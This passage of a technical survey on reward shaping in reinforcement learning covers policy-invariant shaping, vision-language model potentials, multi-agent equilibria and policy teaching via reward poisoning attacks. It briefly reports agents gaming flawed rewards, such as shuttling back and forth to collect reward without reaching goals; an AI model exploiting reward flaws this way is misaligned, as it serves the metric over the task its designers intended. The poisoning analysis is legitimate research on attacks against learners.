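In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first step. After that, the agent must add back the current potential, which is no longer 0. Otherwise, it in effect maximises the task reward plus the advice, and bad advice can change what it does.

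They demonstrated this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3, and a teacher who gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can finish for a reward of 1, but once it receives the advice in full, repeatedly stepping away and back is worth more, at 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. Over 50 runs, the agent with converted advice failed to settle on the best policy, and more exploration at the start did not help. An agent without advice learned the task. The original experiments had not exposed the problem because they used only good advice, which speeds up learning.

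Adding back the current potential restores the guarantee, but on the same grid, agents with good advice then learned more slowly than agents with none. Recommended actions have negative potentials, which keep falling as the agent learns them. Suppose past shaping rewards have raised a recommended action's Q-value by 0.5, but its potential has since reached −1. Adding back −1 leaves the action's value 0.5 lower than it would be without advice.

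Behboudian and colleagues therefore stopped changing the reward. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΨ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, when the agent becomes an ordinary learner. PIES still learned the best policy when the advice was bad. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task.

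The designer must still decide how long to trust the advice. On the small grid, the researchers tried several values of C for each teacher and used 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't choose this way, and a slow fade-out prolongs the harm from bad advice.

### Correcting a bonus only when it would change the choice

Fading out a bonus harms learning if the agent still needs it late in training. This can happen in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. A standard choice is random network distillation (RND), which gives larger rewards for unfamiliar states. RND can distort behaviour, because an agent may seek out danger just to see something new.

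In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested earlier remedies in this game. One gives exploration bonuses throughout an episode and cancels them all with a penalty at the end. Because of discounting, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. The game can last 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a final penalty of more than 10¹⁹. The agents soon learned to stand still. Cancelling each bonus one step later avoids such large penalties but also removes most of the encouragement to explore.

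Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if it would alter which actions look good. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward and for the bonuses. Let V_E and V_I be the value of the current state under each, following the agent's current policy. Let Q_E be the action's Q-value for the task reward and F its bonus. The method adds a correction to F:

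- if Q_E < V_E, min(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − F − γV_I(s′) − ε);
- if Q_E ≥ V_E, max(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − F − γV_I(s′)).

Here ε is a tiny positive number. Once bonuses are included, an action that is worse for the task than the current policy must still look worse, and an action that is at least as good must still look at least as good. The table shows three actions in a state where V_E = 5 and V_I = 1, so the actions are compared against V_E + V_I = 6.

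| Action | Q_E | Bonus now and later, F + γV_I(s′) | Total | Correction | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse for the task, large bonus | 4 | 3 | 7 | −1 − ε | just under 6 |
| Worse for the task, small bonus | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Better for the task, no bonus | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

Unlike the repayment methods, ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every reward, so it can't change the best policy. A repayment method would still cancel this bonus, but an ideal version of ADOPS, using values under the best policy, would not change it. ADOPS also works for tasks that never end and for bonuses that depend on later actions.

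The proof for the practical version assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the learner never settles on a policy if changing its action in one state would clearly be better. Early in training the estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues tried a variant, ADOPES, that phases the correction in from 0 to full strength. They compared final scores with those of agents trained on the uncorrected RND bonus. A p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

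| Treatment of the bonus | Runs | Result against the uncorrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Repay everything at the end | 1 for each of two versions | Never scored a point |
| Repay one step later | 10 for each of two versions | Worse (p = 0.009 and 0.031) |
| Fade out by halfway, adapted from PIES | 20 | Worse (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Better, but no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Better (p = 0.038) |

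Agents with the fading bonus did well at first, then declined as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Both ADOPS and ADOPES clearly beat them, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that either beats an uncorrected bonus is weaker. Only ADOPES reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, in one of several comparisons, and the researchers tested only one game.

### Why a good potential can still slow learning

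None of these guarantees concerns learning speed, and theory about it is limited. Bahrpeyma cites work by Laud and DeJong on the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping makes that number small, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, looked instead at what happens when an agent first tries an action. Suppose every Q-value starts at Q₀ and the task gives a reward r for an ordinary step. Q-learning raises the action's Q-value on the first update if r + F + γQ₀ is more than Q₀, or

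r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Shaping guides exploration well if moves to a higher potential pass this test and other moves fail it. Whether this happens depends on the potential, the task reward and the starting Q-values.

Shaping can fail even when each state's potential is its true value. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where it gives the best moves a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 still had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps, while those starting at 0 did much better. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a starting value of 1, for example, an action's Q-value rises on the first try only if its shaped reward is above 0.05. Even the best moves fall short of that, so the agent keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried. With a starting value of −1, the threshold is −0.05, so a wrong move with a shaped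 reward of −0.01 rises in value and the agent repeats it.

An engineer can correct the mismatch by shifting the potential. Adding b / (γ − 1) to the potential of every state except final ones adds b to every shaping reward between those states. The right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

which moves the threshold for F to where it would be with r and Q₀ both at 0. If Q₀ = 1, r = 0 and γ = 0.95, then b = 0.05 and the potential falls by 1. In experiments on a grid with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each one, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps, although the potential always pointed straight at the goal.

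The shift can cause problems where episodes end, because final states must keep a potential of 0. If each step has a reward of −1 and Q₀ = 0, then b = 1 and the potential falls by 20. The agent gets those 20 back whenever an episode ends, even if it ran out of time. In the grid that penalises each step, some of the five runs with the right shift learned very quickly. Others kept returning to a place where time had run out before, and did not learn the task before training ended. Random exploration should eventually break this habit, so in theory the agent can still learn the best policy, but that may take far longer than an engineer can wait.

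Similar effects appeared when a neural network replaced the table of Q-values. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, the agent solved the task reliably only when the shift was b = 0 or b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, as the formula suggests. In Cart Pole, where each step with the pole upright earns 1, shifts of zero or less helped, while positive shifts kept performance close to zero. Each result is an average of ten training runs.

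Rescaling the potential can't replace the shift. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, other steps give 0 and Q-values start at 0, the potentials have to stay between 0 and 1. With a potential of 10 next to the goal, the final step would earn 1 − 10 = −9, and the agent would at first learn to avoid finishing.

Small steps forward pose a further problem. If the potential is positive, a small increase δ earns a negative shaping reward unless

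δ > Ψ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ.

With γ = 0.95 and a current potential of 1, the potential has to increase by more than 0.053 for the shaping reward to be positive. Müller and Kudenko address this by using 32 raised to the power of the original potential. The original potential then has to increase by only about 0.015, whatever its current value.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

These experiments used potentials designed by people. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) instead obtains them from vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The system shows the model two camera images of a robot and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A smaller network learns from the answers to score each image. The system squeezes this score into the range 0 to 1 and multiplies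 it by 0.9 to get the potential, which therefore stays below the goal reward of 1. As the robot explores, the system collects new answers and updates the potential.

Two small open models, with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, supplied the answers. To measure their accuracy, the researchers had them compare 100 images per task in every combination and order. Always picking the first image would be right 49.5% of the time. The table compares learning with the potential against learning from the goal reward alone, over five runs per task.

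| Task | Correct answers | Learning with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with a hand-designed reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

The larger model favoured the second image in at least 80% of its answers on the button, window, door and drawer tasks. Answers only slightly better than chance still helped. A competing system that adds the learned score directly to the goal reward did about as well on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks, where errors in the answers could give a worse policy more reward.

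The researchers also controlled the accuracy directly on the door task by replacing the model with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Over 20 runs per setting, agents clearly learned faster once at least 60% of the answers were right. When most were wrong, agents tended to start out behind those without shaping, but they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong, and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential may at least have made the robot explore more.

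A potential that points the wrong way is therefore not always worse than one that points the right way but has the wrong offset. The robot recovered from entirely reversed advice, while agents on the grid stalled even though their potential pointed straight at the goal. However, the tasks and learning algorithms differed, and the robot's algorithm has exploration built in.

### Stored experience, neural networks and changing scales

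Modern learning programs often store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which makes a changing potential harder to use. Suppose an agent moved from a state with a potential of 1 to one with a potential of 2, and the two potentials have since risen to 3 and 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the program could calculate several different shaping rewards for this stored step, depending on which potentials it uses.

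| Potentials used | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Both old | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Both new | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 |
| Old on leaving, new on arrival | 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 |

The last option breaks the cancellation and loses the guarantee. Using both old values reproduces the reward the agent originally received, but the program then learns from a mixture of rewards based on many potentials. Using both new values gives ordinary shaping with a fixed potential until the next update.

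The vision-language system recalculates its stored rewards after each update, and Müller and Kudenko cite the theorem for changing potentials to justify this. Bahrpeyma argues that the theorem does not cover this procedure, and that Müller and Kudenko's description does not make clear whether both potentials in each reward are new. If they are, each update produces a new shaped task with the same best policy, but a learner whose rewards keep changing may not reach that policy.

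When the potential comes from a neural network agent's own value estimates, those estimates affect the rewards that train the network. Existing analyses of this feedback cover only learners that store their value estimates in tables. A network that produces the potential also won't output 0 at final states by itself, so the program has to set the potential to 0 there.

Many programs also divide rewards by a running measure of their size. This is harmless if the divisor is fixed, but a changing divisor can stop bonuses and penalties from cancelling. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 for reaching B, and the divisor doubles before it leaves. The penalty for leaving is then 0.56 instead of 1.11. After discounting, that penalty is worth only 0.5, so the agent keeps half the bonus. Subtracting a running average from the rewards can also change the best policy in a task that ends, just as the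 constant reward per step did for the corridor robot.

Engineers can reduce these problems by changing the potential only at set intervals and discarding stored steps when they do, but they then have to collect more experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing ways of handling stored rewards.

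## Shaping when several agents learn at once

A bad potential can greatly slow a single learner, but it doesn't change which policy is best. When several agents learn together, it can also lead them to a worse final result. Potential-based shaping doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, but many games have more than one, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

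Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the single-agent theorem to Markov games. The designer gives each agent i its own potential Ψᵢ and adds

Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΨᵢ(s′) − Ψᵢ(s)

to that agent's reward. The potentials can differ between agents, and some agents can go without. The conditions on discount factors and final states are the same as for a single agent. A set of policies, one for each agent, is then a Nash equilibrium of the new game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the old one.

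Devlin and Kudenko's proof holds the other agents' policies fixed and asks what agent i gains by changing its own. As with a single agent, the extra rewards along any path add up to −Ψᵢ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Uᵢ is agent i's expected total reward before shaping, its gain from switching from policy π to policy π′ is

[Uᵢ(π′) − Ψᵢ(s₀)] − [Uᵢ(π) − Ψᵢ(s₀)] = Uᵢ(π′) − Uᵢ(π).

Agent i's gain from changing its policy is the same after shaping as before, and other agents' shaping terms don't affect this gain because they aren't part of agent i's reward. A change of policy therefore benefits the agent after shaping only if it did before. The same reasoning applies to approximate equilibria. If no agent could gain more than 0.1 by changing its policy before shaping, none can afterwards.

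Lu and colleagues instead look at the one-shot game the agents in effect play in each state. Shaping lowers all of agent i's payoffs in state s by the same amount, Ψᵢ(s), so it can't change the agent's best choice.

### What the converse shows

Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the added terms are not potential-based, there may be a Markov game whose equilibrium they change.

Their example puts the single-agent counterexample inside a game. Player 1 chooses between two routes, and the added terms reverse its choice. The other players' actions don't affect where player 1 goes or what it earns, so the example doesn't involve any strategic interaction.

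The converse allows other terms to leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged, as a bonus of 0.5 for cooperating does in the one-shot dilemma. It covers only terms that depend on the current and next states, whereas payments in games usually depend on actions. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem as a "necessary and sufficient" condition, which is correct only for a guarantee that has to hold in every game.

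### Why shaping cannot enforce a non-equilibrium

If the designer's target is not a Nash equilibrium, some agent can gain by deviating from it. Potential-based shaping leaves that gain unchanged because the potentials cancel, however large they are, so the target is still not an equilibrium. To make it one, the designer has to add a term that is not potential-based and that removes every agent's gain from deviating.

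The one-shot dilemma has only one state before it ends, so a potential adds the same number to every outcome. If that state has a potential of −1 and the end has a potential of 0, every outcome gains 1. The table compares this with paying each player the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Row's reward | Column cooperates: Row cooperates / defects | Column defects: Row cooperates / defects | Row's gain from defecting |
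|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoff | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | 2 or 1 |
| With the potential | 4 / 6 | 1 / 2 | 2 or 1 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 | −1 or −3 |

When each player receives the sum of both payoffs, cooperation is strictly dominant, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is a different game with a different answer. A designer may have good reasons to prefer it, but should describe it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve the original one. If the payoffs are money, the change also costs more than necessary. The designer pays each player an extra 3 when both cooperate, or 6 in total, while the cheapest promise that secures cooperation costs 4.

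A potential can seem to get around this when players repeat the game and remember the last round, so that the state is the last pair of actions. Suppose the potential is 10 after mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise, the discount factor is 0.9, and both players have just cooperated. If Column cooperates again, defection looks much worse for Row, whose next reward is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2 for cooperating and 5 + 0 − 10 = −5 for defecting.

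The comparison changes once Row counts later rounds. Suppose Column always cooperates. With shaping, always cooperating is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 to Row, and always defecting is worth −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40. Without shaping, the values are 30 and 50. Shaping lowers both by 10, so defecting is still better by 20. The potential would change the choice of a player who looked only one round ahead, and it can affect what a learner tries early on, but it doesn't change the best response.

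### How early rewards can select an equilibrium

The actions a learner tries early can have lasting effects if the repeated game has several equilibria. Players who remember the last round can use a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players chose the same action in that round and otherwise defects. Two Pavlov players keep cooperating. If one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

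In the dilemma used so far, a player who defects against Pavlov gains 2 at once and loses 2 in the next round. Discounting makes that later loss smaller than the gain, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1. Reducing a lone defector's reward from 5 to 4 cuts the immediate gain to 1, which makes Pavlov an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Always defecting is still an equilibrium after this change.

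Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used this version of the game with a discount factor of 0.9. They set the potential of each state to its value when both players follow Pavlov, and used these potentials as the starting Q-values, which has the same effect as shaping the rewards. The shaped learner played 40,000 rounds against an ordinary Q-learner. The table gives the learner's average reward over the last 5,000 rounds, from 1,000 runs.

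| Learner | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 |
| With shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 |

Shaping mostly improved the worst runs and hardly changed the typical one. Against an opponent that always cooperated, agents learned to defect and earned about 3.97 per round with or without shaping, so shaping didn't stop them from finding the best response. Babes and colleagues caution that the advantage disappears if the opponent learns too slowly, because the shaped agent then adapts to the opponent before the opponent adapts to it.

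Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that starting values can decide whether learners cooperate at all. They studied two copies of a Q-learner that share one table of Q-values, remember one round and begin by always defecting. With the payoffs and discount factor that Babes and colleagues used, their conditions for learners who never explore include these ranges for the starting Q-value of cooperating:

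- after mutual defection, between 10 and about 19.5;
- after mutual cooperation, between about 19.5 and 30.

Defecting forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. As the agents keep defecting, their Q-value for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 10 until it drops below the starting value for cooperating. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because defecting still has the higher Q-value after mutual cooperation. Alternating is worth about 19.5, counted from a round in which they defect. The Q-value for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 19.5, and once it drops below the starting value for cooperating in that state, the agents cooperate from then on. If the starting value for cooperating after mutual defection had been below 10, they would never have stopped defecting.

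A potential can produce starting values in these ranges. It raises the Q-values of both actions in a state equally, so the agents still begin by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore a little and saw similar behaviour in learners that use neural networks.

### A potential that leads to a worse equilibrium

Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping remains equivalent to changing the starting Q-values when several agents learn. If a single Q-learner keeps exploring, experience eventually corrects bad starting Q-values. But with several learners, each agent's experience depends on what the others do, and one agent's early choices can keep the whole group from reaching part of the game.

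They demonstrated this with a small coordination game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe option, which pays 9, and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents pick *a* or *b*, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The three equilibria are taking the safe option, matching on *a* and matching on *b*. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better to play safe.

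Devlin and Kudenko trained the agents with Q-learning for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Both potentials had a value of 5 at the start and 10 at the risky stage. The good potential rose to 15 after a match, and the bad one after a mismatch. A fourth group received bonuses with no later deductions, including 30 for a mismatch.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
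| None | To match in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | To match in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | To play safe, and almost never to match |
| Plain bonuses that favour mismatching | To mismatch |

The theorem explains why the plain bonuses made agents settle on a mismatch and the bad potential didn't. The bonus of 30 outweighs the loss of 10 and creates a new equilibrium. The bad potential can't create one, but it can still hinder learning. At the risky stage it adds 5 for a mismatch and subtracts 10 for a match, which steers the agents towards mismatching. The penalty of 10 for a mismatch then gives agent 1 a reason to avoid the risky option, so the agents get few chances to discover the reward for matching.

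The bad potential also made the agents settle sooner, reaching the safe equilibrium after about 10,000 episodes, while agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle. An engineer who looked only at how quickly behaviour stabilised would therefore prefer the bad potential to no shaping. In this game, playing safe reduces the reward only from 10 to 9, but the theorem does not limit how much worse one equilibrium can be than another.

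### Learning a replacement reward

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) tried to preserve equilibria without a potential function. Their system replaces the task reward with the output of a neural network. The network is trained on pairs of short recorded paths to give a higher total reward to the path that earned more task reward.

The theory behind ARMS again holds the other agents' policies fixed. If the learned reward ranks all of an agent's possible paths exactly as the task reward does, the agent has the same best responses under both rewards. If this is true for every agent, whatever the others do, the Nash equilibria are also the same.

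This guarantee requires an environment without chance. For example, suppose an agent can choose between a certain task reward of 1 and an equal chance of 0 or 3. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. A learned reward that replaces the 1 with a 2 and leaves the 0 and 3 unchanged ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but it makes the certain outcome better, since the gamble still averages 1.5. The same problem arises if the other agents randomise, as they must in the equilibrium of matching pennies. In practice, the network also only approximates the ranking.

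Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20-by-20 grid where 30% of the cells were obstacles. Agents had to reach a series of goals without blocking one another. Each earned 0.01 for every step onto a marked point along its planned route, but received the accumulated reward only once every 20 steps. They compared ARMS with no shaping and with shaping that used a potential based on distance to the goal. The table gives results for independent PPO, a standard learning method. Rewards are averages over ten training runs, and collisions are averages over 50 new maps.

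| Agents | Task reward in training: none / potential / ARMS | Collisions per step: none / potential / ARMS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 / 1,414 / 2,117 | 1.4 / 1.4 / 1.1 |
| 16 | 1,213 / 1,307 / 2,156 | 2.9 / 3.0 / 2.0 |
| 32 | 1,023 / 1,077 / 2,072 | 7.8 / 6.6 / 4.3 |

ARMS helped most when rewards were rare and had no advantage when they arrived immediately. With a delay of 30 steps, 16 agents collected 1,800 using ARMS, compared with 763 without shaping. The distance potential helped less, perhaps because it ignored obstacles.

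However, the ARMS agents that collected these high training rewards reached almost no goals. With 16 agents, the whole group reached about one goal every 500 steps (0.002 per step), and an episode lasted only 256 steps. The task reward rewarded agents for stepping onto a marked point but didn't penalize them for stepping back, so they could collect reward by moving back and forth. The same flaw made the bicycle program ride in circles, but here it is in the task reward itself, so a method that preserves the equilibria of that reward also preserves the flaw.

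Making the agents explore more raised the rate to 0.031 goals per step with 16 agents, and from 0.010 to 0.118 with 32. The collision figures come from agents trained with this extra exploration. Abboud and Gal give goal rates only for ARMS, so their figures don't show whether agents reach more goals with it than with the other methods.

### How safe shaping is with several agents

The invariance theorem proves that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. It doesn't address whether learners stay near a particular equilibrium, which depends on how they learn. Papers on multi-agent learning often cite the theorem as evidence that shaping is safe. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, concludes that the Nash equilibrium will remain "stable and unchanged", but the theorem doesn't establish stability.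 Garrido-Merchán more accurately says that shaping preserves the set of equilibria but not which of them the learners reach.

De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues write in *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems* that shaping speeds up learning "without losing any theoretical convergence guarantees", but with several agents there may be no such guarantees in the first place. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several common methods, including independent PPO, have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when they use neural networks. The same paper analyses Nash-Q, which calculates an equilibrium in each state, and finds that small estimation errors can change which equilibrium Nash-Q chooses.

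*MARS-RA* (2026) states that potential-based shaping can "safely embed arbitrary rewards" by turning them into changing potentials. It cites the 2015 method of Harutyunyan and co-authors, but Behboudian and colleagues found that this method can fail even for one agent.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) are more careful in *SAT-MARL*, saying that shaping may improve or worsen performance. But their own design shows how easily the guarantee can become meaningless. They trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory with no separate task reward, only changes in a potential that counted finished tasks, elapsed steps and violations such as collisions. If such a reward met all the theorem's conditions, every joint policy would earn the same total, and the agents would have no reason to prefer one to another. In most of their experiments the reward didn't meet the conditions, because the shaping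 used a discount factor of 1 and the learners used 0.95.

In a two-player zero-sum game, as Lu and colleagues note, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. A change of equilibrium therefore can't hurt either player. If the learners reach an equilibrium, shaping can affect only how long they take and which of several equally good strategies they use. If a game has only one equilibrium and the learners reach it, shaping can affect only how long they take. In the coordination game, by contrast, the designer's choice of potential determined whether the agents earned 10 or 9.

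## Rewards that make one learner adopt a chosen policy

Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, so a designer who wants an agent to adopt a different policy has to change the rewards in some other way. The designer will usually want to change them as little as possible. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, call this problem policy teaching. Their main example is a child who likes to stop at the park after school and whose parents can offer small rewards for coming home.

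### Paying a child to come home

In a simplified version, the child can walk home through the park or along a road. He reaches the park or the road after one step and can be home after two. Each step in the park is worth 1 to him, the road is worth 0 and getting home is worth 1.5. His discount factor is 0.7. Once he is in the park, staying there forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.33, while going home after one step is worth 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.05, so he stays.

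He will leave the park once getting home is worth more than 3.33, so the parents need to add slightly more than 1.83 to the existing 1.5. He collects this addition after two steps, so its discounted value at the start of the walk is 0.49 × 1.83, or about 0.90. He still goes through the park, because that adds 1 along the way. To get him to take the road, the parents must also offer slightly more than 1 for using it, which brings the discounted total to about 1.60. If that total can be at most 1, the parents can get him home but can't keep him out of the park.

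*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) formulates the general problem as a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. The designer minimises the expected discounted total of non-negative payments, subject to a spending limit. In every state, the target action's Q-value must exceed that of every other action by a margin ε, which prevents ties. The fixed target policy determines how often the agent visits each state, so the Q-values and the cost are both linear in the payments.

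The problem is much harder if the designer has no particular policy in mind and wants the best one achievable within a budget of added rewards. Zhang and Parkes proved that this is NP-hard by turning the knapsack problem into an MDP. The agent chooses whether to carry or leave each item in a series. Carrying an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight, and the designer has to make up the loss. The designer must therefore find the set of items with the greatest total value whose total weight fits within the budget. In their tests, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds to solve and those with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes.

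A designer can induce more policies if rewards can depend on the action as well as the state. Zhang and Parkes describe an agent that, in each of two states, can stay or move to the other. No reward that depends only on the state can make it strictly prefer to stay in both, because staying is strictly better only in the state with the higher reward. If the reward can also depend on the action, the designer can reward staying in both states. Rewards of this kind can make any single policy strictly optimal.

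### The smallest change that works

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, allow the designer to lower rewards as well as raise them. The agent maximises its average reward per step, which they write as ρ. They assume that every policy visits every state. The designer changes the reward R to R′ and solves

minimise ‖R′ − R‖ₚ subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π.

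The norm ‖ ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = 1 it is the sum of the changes to all the rewards, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single change.

The number of policies grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there are 1,048,575 alternatives to the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the designer needs to check only the target's neighbours, which are the 30 policies that differ from it in one state.

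To see why this is enough, suppose every neighbour falls short of the target by at least ε. Then no change in a single state improves on the target, so the target is the only optimal policy. A policy that differs from the target in several states is therefore not optimal, and switching it back to the target action in some state must improve it. Repeating this gives a series of policies, each better than the last, that ends at the target, and the policy just before the target is a neighbour. The original policy is no better than that neighbour, so it also falls short by at least ε.

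The cost depends on how far ahead the neighbours are to begin with. For the neighbour that takes action a in state s, let μ(s) be the share of time it spends in s, and define

χ(s, a) = max(0, [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε] / μ(s)).

This is how much the designer would have to lower the reward for a in s to put the neighbour ε behind. If the neighbour spends a quarter of its time in s, for example, lowering its average by 0.1 means lowering that reward by 0.4. Making all these reductions enforces the target, so a solution always exists and costs at most ‖χ‖ₚ. Rakhsha and colleagues also proved a lower bound:

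(α / 2) × (largest χ) ≤ lowest cost ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ.

Here α measures how much the possible next states overlap. It is 1 if every action in every state leads to the same distribution of next states. If two choices can never lead to the same next state, α is 0 and the lower bound carries no information.

Both bounds can be exact. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a target action that earns 0.4 and an alternative that earns 1.0, with a required margin of 0.1. There is only one state, so α = 1 and χ = 0.7 for the alternative. If cost is the largest single change, the designer does best to raise the target's reward by 0.35 and lower the alternative's by 0.35, for a cost of 0.35, which equals the lower bound. If cost is the sum of the changes, it is 0.7 however the designer divides the change between the two rewards, which equals the upper bound.

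A designer who can change only the transition probabilities has less power than one who can change the rewards. For instance, if every reward is the same, all policies earn the same average reward, and no change to the transitions can make the target policy earn more than the others.

### A helpful teacher and a hostile one

Unlike Zhang and Parkes, who write about parents and teachers, Rakhsha and colleagues write about an attacker who corrupts an agent's rewards and wants to avoid detection. In the longer version of their work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), they note that such an attack is mathematically the same as machine teaching, in which a teacher chooses the data a learner sees.

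The equations include the limits on the designer but not the designer's intentions. The parents can only add rewards and have a budget, while the attacker can also take rewards away and is penalised for the size of each change. In both cases, the designer must know the agent's original rewards and the transition probabilities, and the agent must maximise the new rewards.

### The cost while the agent learns

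An agent that learns by trial and error receives the altered rewards one at a time, so changing an action's reward costs the designer something only when the agent takes that action. This favours lowering the rewards of actions outside the chosen policy, just as fines cost less than bonuses in games.

In the two-action example, suppose the learner's regret under the new rewards is 100 over 10,000 rounds. Each try of the alternative adds 0.1, so the learner tries it 1,000 times. The table compares three ways to create the same margin. Cost is the total size of the changes, whether up or down.

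| Redesign | New rewards: target / alternative | Cost when the agent takes the target / alternative | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the alternative by 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.7 | 700 |
| Change both by 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 3,500 |
| Raise the target by 0.7 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 0 | 6,300 |

The gap widens with time. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 1,000 after a million rounds, which means the learner tries the alternative 10,000 times. Lowering the alternative's reward then takes a total change of 7,000, or 0.007 per round, while adding a bonus to the target takes 693,000, or about 0.69 per round.

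A larger margin can reduce the total deduction further. If the designer lowers the alternative's reward by 1.2, the margin is 0.6, and a learner with a regret of 100 tries the alternative only about 167 times. The deductions then total 200 instead of 700, assuming the larger deduction doesn't also increase the learner's regret.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove the general version. The designer leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and lowers every other reward by χ. If the learner is no-regret, the share of steps on which it departs from the target policy then falls to zero, as does the average amount per step by which the designer changes the reward.

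The test used a chain of four states in which the target policy was always to move right. When deductions applied only to the alternatives, the learner adopted the target and the average change to its rewards per step shrank towards zero. Under the redesign with the smallest overall change, the total change accumulated over time kept growing in proportion to time, because that redesign altered rewards the learner kept collecting. For an agent that plans in advance, the redesigns were instead compared by their largest single change, which was often much smaller for the redesign that could also alter the target's rewards.

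### When the learner's model rules out the target

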